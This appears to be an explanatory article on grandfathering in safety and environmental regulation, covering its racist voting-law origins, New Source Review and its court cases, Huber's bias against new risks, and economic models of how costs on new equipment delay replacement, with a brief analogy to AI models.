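# Grandfathering: safety rules that bind new entrants more strictly than incumbents

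## What grandfathering is and why lawmakers use it

Grandfathering means exempting things that already exist from all or part of a new rule. For example, a legislature might tighten emission limits for power stations but apply the new limits only to stations that begin construction after a certain date. Older stations can then keep operating under the rules that applied when they were built. Similar exemptions exist for nuclear reactors, airliners, houses, cars and food ingredients. The issue has recently come up for artificial intelligence too, since a law that covers only new AI models leaves older ones under looser rules.

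Critics say grandfathering creates a new source bias, in which owners keep old units longer or use them more because the rules add costs only to new ones. This matters for safety only if the old units are also more dangerous, which is a separate claim.

Economists have a broader term, vintage-differentiated regulation, for any rule whose strictness depends on when a unit entered service. Grandfathering is its commonest form. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, found such rules all over American law, from the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act to workplace safety and building codes. Later vintages usually get the stricter treatment, though it is possible to design a rule that speeds investment up: the 1990 limits on nitrogen oxides offered early adopters a less ambitious standard. (Environmental economists also say "grandfathering" when a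 government hands out tradable pollution permits free, according to past emissions. That is a different policy.)

Many exemptions last until a trigger, usually a modification of the unit, brings the unit under the current rule. A sunset clause ends an exemption on a fixed date or after a fixed amount of use. A reopener lets the regulator revise an approval when stated conditions arise. An owner who loses an exemption often has to retrofit, which means adding a control to a unit already in service.

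### Three American regimes

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new plants to meet federal technology standards and left existing plants to the states. Varadarajan (2003), in *Billboards and Big Utilities*, describes how Congress tried to narrow the gap in 1977 with permit programmes commonly known together as New Source Review (NSR). Under these programmes, an old plant that undergoes a major modification counts as new. Nuclear and aviation regulators use different criteria for what counts as new.

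| Regime | Who is exempt | What ends the exemption | Who may impose new duties on old units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, including NSR | Large pollution sources older than the federal standard for their category | A major modification by the owner | States, through their air-quality plans; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), through separate programmes such as the one on acid rain |
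| Nuclear backfit rule | Reactors and designs that already have approval | A backfit, meaning a new or changed requirement for an approved plant or design | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which must usually show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost |
| Aircraft type certification | Designs with an existing type certificate, including new aircraft of those designs | A significant design change, and then mainly for the parts it affects | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), through orders on unsafe conditions and through retrofit rules |

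In aviation, a design's certification basis is the set of airworthiness rules, as of a given date, that the design must meet. A manufacturer can carry over much of an old basis to a derivative aircraft, a new version that the FAA approves by amending the older design's type certificate.

Exemptions under these regimes are only partial. Old coal plants, for instance, were always subject to state air-quality rules. The regimes also differ in what triggers the newer requirements. The owner of a coal plant or the maker of an aircraft can often keep the old terms by not modifying the plant or design, whereas the NRC can require a backfit at a reactor whose owner has changed nothing, if it can justify the requirement.

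### Where the word comes from

The original grandfather clauses were voting laws. Seven Southern states adopted them between 1895 and 1910, according to the Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's entry *grandfather clause*. Louisiana's 1898 version, which History Matters reprints, required a man to show that he could read and write or that he owned property worth at least $300. It waived both tests for anyone entitled to vote on or before January 1, 1867, and for his sons and grandsons, provided they registered before September 1, 1898. Black men in the South could not yet vote at the start of 1867, so the waiver went to white men.

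In Texas Public Radio's *The Racial History Of The 'Grandfather Clause'*, the Harvard law professor Michael Klarman says that the clauses themselves disenfranchised nobody. They exempted poor whites whom the literacy tests would have disenfranchised, and who might otherwise have opposed the tests strongly enough to defeat them. The exemption won the support that the restriction needed, and the same point applies to power stations.

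The Supreme Court struck down the clauses in 1915, in *Guinn v. United States*, but left literacy tests in place. Oklahoma responded with a law that lasted until 1939. It kept everyone who had registered in 1914 on the rolls and gave Black citizens from April 30 to May 11, 1916 to register or permanently lose the right to vote.

*Grandfather clause* (2022), an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins, cites a use of the phrase in a Charlotte newspaper from February 1899. By 1919 an engineering magazine was using it for bills to license engineers, where a "grandfather's clause" would exempt people already practicing. Most speakers no longer think of the phrase's history, but some do. The Massachusetts Appeals Court declined to use the word in a 2020 zoning dispute over a structure older than the zoning rules, according to ABA Journal's *Appeals court won't use word 'grandfathering' because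 of racist origins*. "Grandfathering" remains the standard term in writing on regulation.

### Old units, old designs and established firms

People arguing about grandfathering often shift between several meanings of "incumbent". Sometimes they mean an old unit, such as a coal boiler from 1965. Boilers wear out, so an exemption for old units covers fewer of them over time, however slowly.

Sometimes the exemption covers an old design that a manufacturer still produces. An airliner built last month can be subject to rules written decades ago. The lawyer and engineer Peter Huber gives examples from food and chemicals in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983). Food law, for instance, sets apart substances "generally recognized as safe", which earned that status because they were already familiar when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) polled scientists in the late 1950s. A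 batch made today has the same status. Exemptions of this kind do not shrink as equipment wears out, because manufacturers keep making exempt products for as long as customers want them.

Sometimes the incumbent is an established firm. It may own many exempt units, but it has to meet the new rule like any newcomer when it expands.

AI models fit awkwardly into this scheme. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts until the system performs well. Its training compute is the total amount of calculation that training takes. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day, and laws usually define it by training compute. If the developer releases the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Otherwise the developer can stop serving the model,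 which is called model retirement; deprecation is the notice that comes before it. An old model is more like an old design still in production than like an old boiler, because every copy of its weights is identical and copying costs very little.

### Efficiency and fairness

Defenders of grandfathering usually cite cost first. An engineer designing a new plant can leave room for pollution controls and size everything else around them. The owner of an existing plant has to fit the same equipment into whatever space there is, and may have to shut down during the work. Stavins accepts that a given amount of pollution is often cheaper to control at a new plant, but calls this a short-term view because it ignores how the gap between the standards for old and new plants affects decisions about replacement.

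The cost argument also justifies less leniency for old plants than lawmakers have granted. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, agree that new plants should face somewhat stricter standards because they can cut pollution more cheaply. But they want standards to depend on the actual cost of control, which a plant's age only approximates. The cost argument therefore doesn't justify leniency for an old plant that can be retrofitted cheaply. They also judge that Congress set far more lenient standards for old plants than for new ones.

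The other respectable reason is fairness. Owners invested in reliance on the rules in force at the time, and changing those rules later looks like a breach of faith. The Clean Air Act reflects this concern. Varadarajan notes that a plant counts as "new" if construction begins after the EPA *proposes* a standard, even though the final rule may come much later. Builders have notice from the proposal onward, so they cannot claim to have relied on the old rules, and they cannot avoid the standard by rushing to start construction before it becomes final. Varadarajan adds that much of the 1970 division between old and new plants came from worry about the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation.

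A firm bound by the stricter rules may consider grandfathering unfair, because it has to compete with rivals that sell the same electricity under looser rules.

Both reasons support exempting existing units more strongly than exempting new units built to an old design. An aircraft that has not been built yet does not need a retrofit. Its manufacturer has a real interest to protect, because it has already spent money on drawings, tooling and tests, but that interest is weaker than that of an airline with the finished aircraft in its fleet.

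### Who wants the exemption, and who supplies it

Lawmakers also grandfather for political reasons. Owners of existing equipment know who they are and can organise, while most future buyers of new equipment don't yet know that they will be buyers. Stavins cites California's car owners, who fought off a requirement to retrofit their vehicles in the 1960s. Regulation then concentrated on new cars.

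Keohane and his co-authors turned this kind of observation into a theory of a political market, in which firms and interest groups demand particular forms of regulation and legislators supply them in exchange for political support. Surprisingly, established firms have reasons to demand strict standards, as long as the strictest ones apply to newcomers.

Suppose identical firms sell a product at $50, which just covers their average cost. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning follows Stavins's account of an argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock.) The government then caps each firm's pollution, and the firms comply by cutting output. The smaller supply raises the price to, say, $56, while average cost rises only to $53, so every firm now makes a profit of $3 a unit. Normally, newcomers with the same $53 cost would enter until the profit disappeared. But if the standard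 for new plants adds another $4 to a newcomer's cost, a newcomer would have to produce at $57 and sell at $56, so nobody enters and the established firms keep their profit.

Firms may still profit if they can install cleaner equipment instead of cutting output, depending on how strict the standard is. The established firms that benefit most are those that don't plan to expand but have competitors that do, because a firm that expands must pay the new-plant cost itself.

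Legislators, on this account, care more about where costs fall than about their total. A retrofit order imposes costs on a known plant in a known district, and if the plant closes, the people who lose their jobs will know whom to blame. A standard for new plants puts the cost on factories that nobody has built yet, where it is also harder to notice within the much larger cost of construction. Environmental groups often accept this because a strict standard for new sources is progress, at least symbolically.

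This theory shows that established firms stand to gain from a strict standard for newcomers, but it does not show that their lobbying produced one. Keohane and colleagues themselves say that nobody had yet verified these explanations empirically.

*Struggling for Context* (Oren 2016) argues that Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the drafting of the 1970 law, wanted to regulate plants by the harm they did to health. Existing plants would have to do whatever their state needed to meet national air-quality standards, or close. Congress added technology standards for new plants because Nixon administration officials warned that industry would otherwise build in regions with clean air, where states had less reason to be strict. Because the worry was about where firms would build next, it gave no reason to impose the same standards on existing plants.

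If Oren is right, entry barriers explain little about why this exemption was created. There is more evidence for the other half of the theory. The chairmen of both full committees that handled the bill came from West Virginia, a coal state, and Oren finds it hard to imagine the Senate chairman accepting federal controls on existing power plants.

### Huber's old-new division

Huber saw the same pattern well beyond air pollution and described it as a difference in procedure. For old risks, Congress tends to choose standard setting, which lets an activity continue until an agency shows that it is too dangerous and orders a change. For new risks, it tends to choose screening, under which nobody may proceed until the agency gives permission. Cars and coal power are subject to standards, while aircraft and nuclear power are subject to screening.

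An agency that sets standards has to prove that a product is dangerous, whereas screening makes the applicant prove that it is safe, and the agency can refuse even if it knows nothing about the product. The applicant also pays for the tests. Huber gives the example of a perfectly safe pesticide that would earn its maker $19 million but needs $20 million of testing, so the maker never submits it to the agency. Delay also helps companies that already have a product on the market.

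Cost matters much more in regulating existing hazards than in screening new ones. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust in textile mills, reading the statute as requiring limits that the industry as a whole could afford. The government estimated that 15 percent of textile workers would still get the lung disease caused by the dust under that limit. Huber says screening statutes rarely give comparable weight to what is lost when regulators refuse approval.

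Huber argues that Congress regulates new risks more strictly because it believes excluding a new risk is cheaper than cleaning up an old one. Cleaning up requires visible spending and annoys people who are used to the product. Excluding a new product sacrifices only the benefit it would have brought, and the people who would have enjoyed that benefit never find out. Huber doubts the alternative explanation, that old risks are better understood, because much is still uncertain even about asbestos and wood fires.

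Huber's account fits some statutes better than others. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley 2016) discusses fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles, which were new and largely free of federal regulation at the time. Wansley's explanation is that agencies need a lot of information to justify a rule, so they wait, and by the time they have it the industry is politically entrenched. The two accounts are compatible because Huber's bias against the new depends on a law that requires permission in advance. Without such a law, the burden of proof protects new products as well as old ones. Congress can also extend regulation to old products, as it did when it amended the toxic-substances law, one of Huber's main examples, to make the EPA evaluate existing chemicals too (*A Second Act for Risk-Based Chemicals Regulation*, Issues in Science and Technology).

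Huber's most important claim is that most new products replace something, so keeping one out leaves the older product in use. The FDA banned a plastic drinks bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached from it. Before plastic bottles, exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year, but the FDA had no legal power to compare the two. From cases like this he concludes that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. A few well-chosen examples are weak support for such a broad claim, and he doesn't count the cases that went the other way. His proposed reform doesn't depend on the claim, though, because he wanted a single agency to regulate products that substitute for one another and to compare their risks directly before deciding which to restrict.

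## How a cost on new equipment keeps old equipment running

Huber was mainly concerned with products that regulators keep off the market altogether. But a rule can also keep old equipment in use just by making new equipment more expensive, because owners decide when to scrap a machine by comparing it with its replacement.

### The replacement decision

Stavins explains the decision with a short model that follows Maloney and Brady (1988), in *Capital Turnover and Marketable Pollution Rights*. Firms in a competitive market run identical machines. A machine costs M to buy and earns net revenue NR each year, before upkeep. Upkeep costs C(t) a year when the machine is t years old, and C(t) rises as the machine wears out. The firm scraps the machine at age T. At an interest rate of r, a dollar due in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Buying a machine therefore makes sense if

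∫₀ᵀ (NR − C(t)) e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

The left side adds up everything the machine earns between purchase and scrapping, in today's money, and the right side is its price.

A firm that scraps one machine usually buys another, so it wants to maximise the value of an endless series of machines, Π:

Π = ( ∫₀ᵀ (NR − C(t)) e^(−rt) dt − M ) / (1 − e^(−rT))

The top of the fraction is the profit on one machine. Dividing by 1 − e^(−rT) adds the profit on all its successors, which arrive T years apart. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best age for scrapping:

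NR − C(T) = rΠ

The left side is what the firm earns by running the old machine a little longer, and the right side is what it loses by postponing all the later machines. Firms keep adding machines as long as another one would make a profit, so competition pushes Π down to zero. The condition then becomes NR = C(T), so a firm runs a machine until its upkeep equals its net revenue.

Now suppose a rule raises M by requiring pollution controls on new machines only. At the old level of revenue nobody would buy one, so NR has to rise before investment resumes. Existing machines earn the higher revenue too. Their upkeep takes longer to catch up with it, and T increases. Putting NR = C(T) into the buying condition, with the two sides equal, shows this directly:

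M = ∫₀ᵀ (C(T) − C(t)) e^(−rt) dt

The right side increases with T, so a higher price M means a longer life T. As Stavins puts it, the exemption gives an old machine a value that the owner cannot transfer to a new one.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an old unit costs 40 a year plus 2 for each year of its age. A new one costs 80 a year, including upkeep and the purchase price spread over its life. The owner replaces the old unit at year 20, when its annual cost reaches 80 (40 + 2 × 20).

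A new rule then adds 16 a year to the cost of new units and exempts old ones. A new unit now costs 96 a year, and the old one doesn't become that expensive until year 28. In general:

delay = added yearly cost of a new unit / yearly rise in the old unit's cost

In this example, the delay is 16 / 2, or 8 years. The whole delay comes from imposing the 16 only on the new unit. If the owner had to pay the 16 for the old unit as well, its cost would reach 96 in year 20 and the owner would replace it on the original date.

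Suppose the old unit emits 10 a year, a new unit built without the rule emits 4, and a new unit that complies with the rule emits 1. Without the rule, the owner would have been emitting 4 a year from year 20. With it, the owner emits 10 a year until year 28, which is 6 too many for 8 years, or 48 in total. After that the rule saves 3 a year, and it needs 16 years to make up the 48. It breaks even in year 44. In general:

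break-even time after replacement = delay × (old − new) / (new − regulated)

where the three words in brackets stand for the yearly emissions of the old unit, the new unit without the rule and the new unit under the rule.

Small changes to the numbers move the result a long way.

| Case | Year of replacement | Extra emissions from the delay | Yearly saving afterwards | Break-even year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
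| The example above | 28 | 48 | 3 | 44 |
| The old unit's cost starts at 60 and rises by only 1 a year | 36 | 96 | 3 | 68 |
| The rule costs 32 a year and cuts a new unit's emissions to 0.5 | 36 | 96 | 3.5 | About 63 |
| New units emit 10 even without the rule | 28 | 0 | 9 | 28 |

In the third case, the government doubles the cost of the rule to get a slightly cleaner unit and waits almost twenty years longer to break even. Stavins points out that tightening a standard for new units can raise total emissions for a time, even though it eventually lowers them. The last case has the same 8-year delay as the first, but the delay adds no pollution, because without the rule a new unit would have been as dirty as the old one.

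Breaking even here means doing as well as having no rule. A rule that charged old and new units the same 16 a year would have put a unit emitting 1 in place by year 20. Compared with that rule, the exemption adds emissions of 9 a year for 8 years, a total of 72 that is never offset.

### What the example leaves out

The example covers only one replacement. The second unit might be due for scrapping by year 44, so break-even dates that far ahead are rough estimates at best.

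The example also ignores that owners choose how much maintenance to do. Stavins notes that costlier replacements give them a reason to do more of it throughout a machine's life, which lengthens the delay in replacing the machine. Technical progress can shorten the delay. If new units also became cheaper by 1 a year, the gap between old and new would close by 3 a year instead of 2, and the delay would be a little over 5 years.

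Heutel's *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (2010) presents a fuller model for power-station boilers, which allows for obsolescence as well as wear. Besides keeping or scrapping a boiler, owners in the model can add a scrubber (equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust), switch to cleaner coal, change how much they run the boiler, or replace a coal boiler with one that burns oil or gas. An owner who replaces a boiler loses its exempt status, and the model counts that loss as part of the cost of replacement.

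The effect on emissions depends on which fuel the new equipment would have burned. In Heutel's simulations, stricter standards for new boilers reduced investment but did not raise emissions, because the lost investment was in coal boilers rather than the cleaner oil and gas ones. Without the rule's added cost, owners would sometimes have bought a dirty unit rather than the clean one the simple example assumes.

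### The Gruenspecht effect

Economists call the longer life of old equipment the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who studied it in American cars. For a car, the replacement decision usually comes when something breaks. The owner scraps the car if

P − SV < P_R × R

P is the car's price in working order, SV is its scrap value, R is the amount of repair it needs and P_R is the price of a unit of repair. Higher prices for new cars send some buyers to the used market, which raises P and makes more repairs worth paying for. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who crashes an old car and has it towed to a garage. If emission standards have made new cars expensive, the old car is more likely to be worth fixing.

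They also prove the result in a model where every driver has either a new car or a used one. A car is new for one period. Its owner then learns the repair cost and repairs the car if that cost is below the used-car price p. If a share H(p) of cars survives, used cars make up H(p) / (1 + H(p)) of the fleet. A third of the fleet is used if half of cars survive, and 37.5 percent is used if 60 percent survive. A higher new-car price raises demand for used cars, so p rises, more cars survive and the fleet gets older. If people can also go without a car, the fleet still ages, but the total number of used cars may rise or fall because fewer people own cars. Jacobsen and colleagues believe theirs is the first formal derivation of the effect, although Stavins credits Gruenspecht's 1981 doctoral thesis with a detailed theoretical model.

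Gruenspecht's *Differentiated Regulation* (1982) examined the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide standards that applied to new cars from 1981. As Stavins describes it, Gruenspecht estimated from data how strongly price affects scrapping and new-car sales. He then combined those estimates with a separate figure for how much the standards added to the cost of a new car to calculate their effect on total emissions.

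New-car sales were 2 to 5 percent lower over the first five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than they would have been without the new standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxides fell throughout. Six years after the standards took effect, emissions of all three pollutants were lower than they would have been without them, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was down 4.5 percent and hydrocarbons 15 percent. Stavins reports these figures in the past tense, but they must be projections because they come from a 1982 article.

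The early increases are small partly because most buyers still replace their cars on schedule, and the standard immediately cuts emissions from the new ones. Suppose that 5 buyers in 100 keep an old car instead, and that everyone drives the same distance. Total emissions then rise only if the difference in emissions between an old car and a new one under the previous standard is more than 19 times the new standard's reduction per car (95 / 5 = 19). This can be true for one pollutant and not another, which may be why carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides moved in opposite directions.

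Gruenspecht later made a similar argument about California's electric-car mandate in *Zero Emissions Vehicles a Dirty Little Secret* (2001), published in the magazine Resources. From model year 2003, the mandate required between 4 and 10 percent of the vehicles that major manufacturers sold in the state to run on batteries. State officials put the extra cost of making each one at $8,000 to $20,000. Manufacturers would have had to subsidise the electric cars to sell them, and would have raised the prices of their other models to cover the expense. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht forecast that new-car purchases would fall by 2 to 3 percent, and that people keeping older cars would add more emissions than the electric cars saved.

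### Later evidence from cars

Much later, Jacobsen and van Benthem measured the link between prices and scrapping more accurately in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), using American registration records and used-car prices, mainly from 1999 to 2009. They could not compare prices with scrapping directly, because other factors, such as mechanics' wages, affect both. Instead, they used changes in petrol prices. When petrol prices rise, the resale value of a Toyota Prius rises relative to that of a Toyota Camry for reasons unrelated to the cost of repairs. They found that owners then scrapped fewer of the efficient cars. On average, a 1 percent rise in a used car's value reduces the scrap rate by about 0.7 percent. In their data, about 10.3 percent of 15-year-old vehicles left the road each year, so a 10 percent rise in value would reduce that to roughly 9.6 percent.

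Jacobsen and van Benthem then used this figure in a model of fuel-economy standards, which likewise apply only to new cars. In the model, people kept used cars longer, which cancelled 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings. Heavy vehicles accounted for a disproportionate share of this effect because manufacturers can meet the standard by selling fewer of them, so people who want one keep old ones running. The loss is large enough to matter when comparing policies.

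The 2008 recession offers a check on the other half of the argument, that slower turnover makes a fleet dirtier. Sales of 2009 models were 35 percent below their pre-recession level, a fall that regulation did not cause. According to Scientific American's *Consumers Hold onto Cars Longer, Making Exhaust Dirtier*, researchers found that the fleet aged more than expected and that its emission rates rose as a result.

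Over the long run, emission standards for new cars have done far more good than harm. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99 percent since the 1960s, and they attribute at least half of the decline to the standards. Using a model that includes the Gruenspecht effect, they estimate that the benefits of the standards for model years 2004 to 2016 were 10 to 15 times the costs.

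Old cars still produce much of the remaining pollution. In Colorado's 2014 inspections, vehicles more than 15 years old produced 30 to 50 percent of the air pollution, depending on the pollutant. The average American vehicle was 6 years old in 1970 and 12 in 2018. Jacobsen and colleagues think better-built cars and the Gruenspecht effect probably both contributed to the increase, but they don't separate the two.

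### When the effect is large

Stavins lists five factors that should make the effect worse. He suggests them as topics for research because few studies had measured them, but most correspond to a term in the formulas above.

Owners can postpone replacement longer when equipment has a long natural life, because the cost of keeping it running usually rises slowly. The temporary increase in emissions that Gruenspecht described lasted a few years because cars wear out fairly quickly. Stavins warns that the "short term" can be very long for power stations and buildings.

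When new equipment gets cleaner quickly, the gap between its emissions and those of old equipment widens, so each year of delay in replacing the old equipment does more damage. If technical progress instead mainly makes new equipment cheaper to buy and run, owners replace sooner.

Owners will soon scrap an old unit whose running costs climb steeply, whatever the rule. Deterioration is harmful when it doesn't raise the owner's costs, as when a car's emission controls wear out but the car still drives well. The worked example holds the old unit's emissions at 10, and the result would be worse if they rose during the 8 extra years.

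The type of rule affects how much the owner of a new unit has to spend. Stavins cites Byron Swift's work on combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and use the waste heat. New Source Review required exhaust controls even on gas turbines that were already very clean. Swift estimated the cost at more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed, at least 25 times what the same reduction would have cost at existing sources. An emissions limit that let owners choose how to meet it might have discouraged far fewer of these plants.

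Finally, the effect depends on market structure. A firm in a competitive market has to save money wherever it can, including by keeping old equipment running. A utility with regulated prices has less reason to do this, because its regulators typically let it pass the cost of pollution controls on to customers. Stavins therefore expected the deregulation of electricity markets to strengthen the effect. He suggested comparing states that had deregulated with states that hadn't, which nobody had yet done in 2005.

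## What counts as a modification under New Source Review

An old coal plant eventually needs new boiler tubes, turbine parts and other large components to keep running. Under NSR, a big enough replacement project ends the plant's exemption, so how long owners can keep operating old plants depends on which projects count as a "modification". The EPA and the utilities have disputed the meaning of that word since the late 1980s.

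### The test, step by step

The Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of," a source if the change makes the source emit more of a pollutant or emit a new one. Congress wrote this definition in 1970 for the federal technology standards and reused it for NSR in 1977. Read literally, it covers almost any work on a plant. Judge Cudahy (1990), in *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly*, pointed out that replacing leaky pipes could qualify if emissions then rose. The EPA's regulations narrow the definition with several exclusions and a minimum emissions increase.

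The owner first asks whether the plant has changed at all. Replacing a part is a physical change, so the answer is nearly always yes. But longer hours or higher output alone do not count, so a plant can burn more coal in a year of high demand and stay exempt.

Routine maintenance, repair and replacement do not count as a modification. The EPA decides case by case what is routine, weighing the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. In *United States v. Ohio Edison Company* (2003), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio distinguished routine work from capital improvements. Routine work recurs regularly and costs little, the plant's own employees usually do it, and the company books it as an expense. Capital improvements are larger and rarer, add value to the unit and often involve outside contractors. These signs are only rough guides. At the plant in that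 case, contractors did even the ordinary repairs inside the boilers because the plant's own staff were not certified to weld pressurised parts.

If the work is not routine, the owner has to estimate its effect on emissions before starting. Only a significant increase counts, which for sulphur dioxide means 40 short tons a year (a short ton is 2,000 pounds). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's NSR "Project Emissions Accounting" Rule* (2026) describes a two-step calculation in which the owner first works out whether the project would cause a significant increase on its own. If it would, the owner can still avoid NSR by showing that cuts elsewhere at the plant at about the same time offset enough of the increase.

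A project that is not exempt at any of these points needs a permit before construction. Where the air meets national standards, the owner must install the best available control technology and analyse the project's effect on the surrounding air. Where the air falls short of the standards, the owner must achieve the lowest emission rate achievable for that kind of source and obtain offsets, which are emission cuts at other sources that make up for the new pollution. The law firm Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of "Begin Actual Construction" for NSR Permitting* (2026) estimates that permits often take a year or more, including the modelling, agency meetings and public comments.

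### Four ways to measure an increase

Much of the litigation has been about how to calculate an increase in emissions. Suppose a boiler emits 1,000 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour and runs 6,000 hours a year because it keeps breaking down. After the owner replaces the worst tubes, it runs 7,000 hours a year and still emits 1,000 pounds an hour.

| Way of measuring | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
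| Hourly rate | 1,000 pounds an hour | 1,000 pounds an hour | None |
| Past actual against projected actual, per year | 3,000 tons | 3,500 tons | 500 tons |
| The same, with operating hours held constant | 3,000 tons | 3,000 tons | None |
| Past actual against potential, per year | 3,000 tons | 4,380 tons | 1,380 tons |

An increase of 500 tons is more than twelve times the 40-ton threshold. At 1,000 pounds an hour, the boiler reaches the threshold with 80 extra hours of operation a year, or a little over three days. So a non-routine repair that prevents one short breakdown each year can count as a modification.

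The hourly measure shows whether the machine has become dirtier or more powerful. It misses the extra pollution when a repaired boiler runs for more hours, which is often the purpose of the repair. A measure that holds the hours constant also misses this pollution.

The potential measure assumes that the boiler will run all 8,760 hours of the year. Hardly any boiler has run that much in the past, so nearly every non-routine project shows an increase, even if the owner plans no extra hours. An owner can avoid this by accepting a legally enforceable cap on hours or emissions.

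Projected actual emissions are the closest measure of the pollution people will breathe, but they depend on a forecast by the company that wants to avoid the permit. Under the EPA's 2002 rules, the owner may exclude emissions that the unit could have produced before the project and that come from an unrelated cause, such as growing demand. If the owner of the hypothetical boiler attributes 950 of the 1,000 extra hours to demand, the increase that counts is 25 tons, and the project needs no permit.

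The baseline for measuring an increase matters just as much. The 2002 rules let a power company choose any two consecutive years from the previous five. If the boiler ran 7,000 hours a year before the tubes began to fail, and those years are recent enough to use, returning to 7,000 hours after the repair does not count as an increase. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld this general approach in 2005.

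### WEPCO and the life-extension project

The first big case concerned five coal units at Port Washington, near Milwaukee, which the Wisconsin Electric Power Company (WEPCO) had brought into service between 1935 and 1950. By the 1980s the air heaters had deteriorated and several steam drums had cracks. WEPCO had shut down one unit for fear that its drum would burst. The company had planned to retire the units in 1992 and 1999, but it then proposed what it called a "life extension" project, spending more than $80 million on renovations that would keep them running until 2010.

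The EPA ruled that the project was a modification. In January 1990 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed that the work was not routine. Neither WEPCO nor the EPA could identify a comparable renovation at another power station. Forty other units had replaced air heaters, but of a different type. The judges feared that exempting such a project would "open vistas of indefinite immunity" for old plants.

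The court also ruled on how to measure emissions. For the 1970 technology standards, which use hourly rates, the EPA had compared what the worn-out units could emit just before renovation with what they could emit afterward. WEPCO wanted to use the units' original capacity as the baseline. The court sided with the EPA, and three of the five units failed the test. An hourly measure is therefore not always lenient, because restoring a unit's lost capacity also raises its hourly emissions.

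The court ruled more favorably for WEPCO on the annual measure of emissions. The EPA had compared the plant's past actual emissions with its potential emissions, assuming the renovated plant would run continuously. The court said that the agency could not ignore the plant's history when the company was replacing old parts with similar ones.

EPA officials redid the calculation in a letter to WEPCO. The plant had operated at about 40 percent of capacity in 1978–79, 27 percent in the baseline years of 1983–84, and less than 10 percent in 1988–89. WEPCO forecast 42 percent after the renovation but wanted the agency to assume that operating hours would stay the same. The officials replied that this method would always show the same emissions before and after, and so would exempt every replacement of this kind.

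On the new figures, WEPCO needed a permit for nitrogen oxides but not for sulphur dioxide, particulates, carbon monoxide or hydrocarbons. The calculation included a planned switch to lower-sulphur coal, which the agency would continue to count only if the company made it legally binding.

### The 1999 lawsuits and two opposite rulings

The WEPCO ruling alarmed other utilities, many of which had life-extension plans of their own. The EPA reassured them in 1991, telling Congress that most projects would differ from the one in WEPCO and that it did not expect the ruling to affect life extension significantly. In November 1999, the Justice Department sued seven utilities on the EPA's behalf over work at their coal plants, and the EPA issued an administrative order against an eighth, the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority. More suits followed, including one against Duke Energy in December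 2000, about twelve years after the company had finished the earliest of the disputed projects.

Two of these cases produced opposite rulings in August 2003. Ohio Edison had spent $136.4 million on eleven projects between 1984 and 1998 at the Sammis plant on the Ohio River. The Ohio district court found that all eleven were modifications. Each replaced major components that the company had never replaced on that unit, to reduce breakdowns, so the unit would run for more hours and pollute more. The plant was still emitting 145,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, even though the company had spent more than $450 million on pollution controls there since 1970.

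The judge also blamed the government, calling the affair "an abysmal breakdown in the administrative process". He thought the law had always been clear and the EPA had failed to enforce it. He didn't accept this as an excuse for the company, but left open that he might consider it when deciding the remedy.

In *United States v. Duke Energy Corporation*, a North Carolina case, Judge Bullock (2003) considered 29 projects at eight coal plants, mostly replacements of boiler tube assemblies. Duke had put some of the units into storage in 1984. In 1985, its chief executive told state regulators that utilities had historically scrapped units of that age and condition. Duke renovated them instead, aiming to run them for another 20 years.

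The EPA argued that work is routine only if owners do it routinely at an individual unit, while Duke argued that it need only be common in the industry. Bullock agreed with Duke. A 1975 regulation had excluded work that was "routine for a source category", and he concluded that Congress had adopted that exclusion along with the definition in 1977. He also noted that the EPA had surveyed what other power stations did when it handled WEPCO, even though the company had admitted that its renovations would happen only once or twice in a unit's life. The agency would have had no reason to do so if the frequency of work at a single unit had settled the matter.

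This is a good argument about the regulation's wording and history, but it makes the trigger weaker as more companies do the same work. Once every utility rebuilds its boilers after 30 years, doing so is routine. The EPA's reading has the opposite problem, because replacing any part that lasts 30 years would be unusual for the individual unit, however ordinary the job.

Bullock also agreed with Duke about emissions. He held that owners should compare emissions before and after a project using the same operating hours, so only a higher hourly rate would count as an increase. The Ohio judge had included emissions from additional operating hours.

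### The 20 percent rule and the Supreme Court

The Bush administration tried to define "routine" with a cost threshold. Its equipment-replacement rule of October 2003 automatically exempted the replacement of a component with a functionally equivalent one if the cost was no more than 20 percent of the cost of replacing the whole process unit, and if the project did not change the unit's basic design or its existing emission limits. The rule would have been much easier to apply than a five-factor test, but it would also have let an owner spend the full price of a new unit over five projects without losing the exemption.

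The D.C. Circuit suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in *New York v. EPA* in 2006. Because the statute refers to "any physical change", the court held that the EPA could not exclude large replacements that increased emissions. The ruling left in place the older, vaguer exclusion for routine work.

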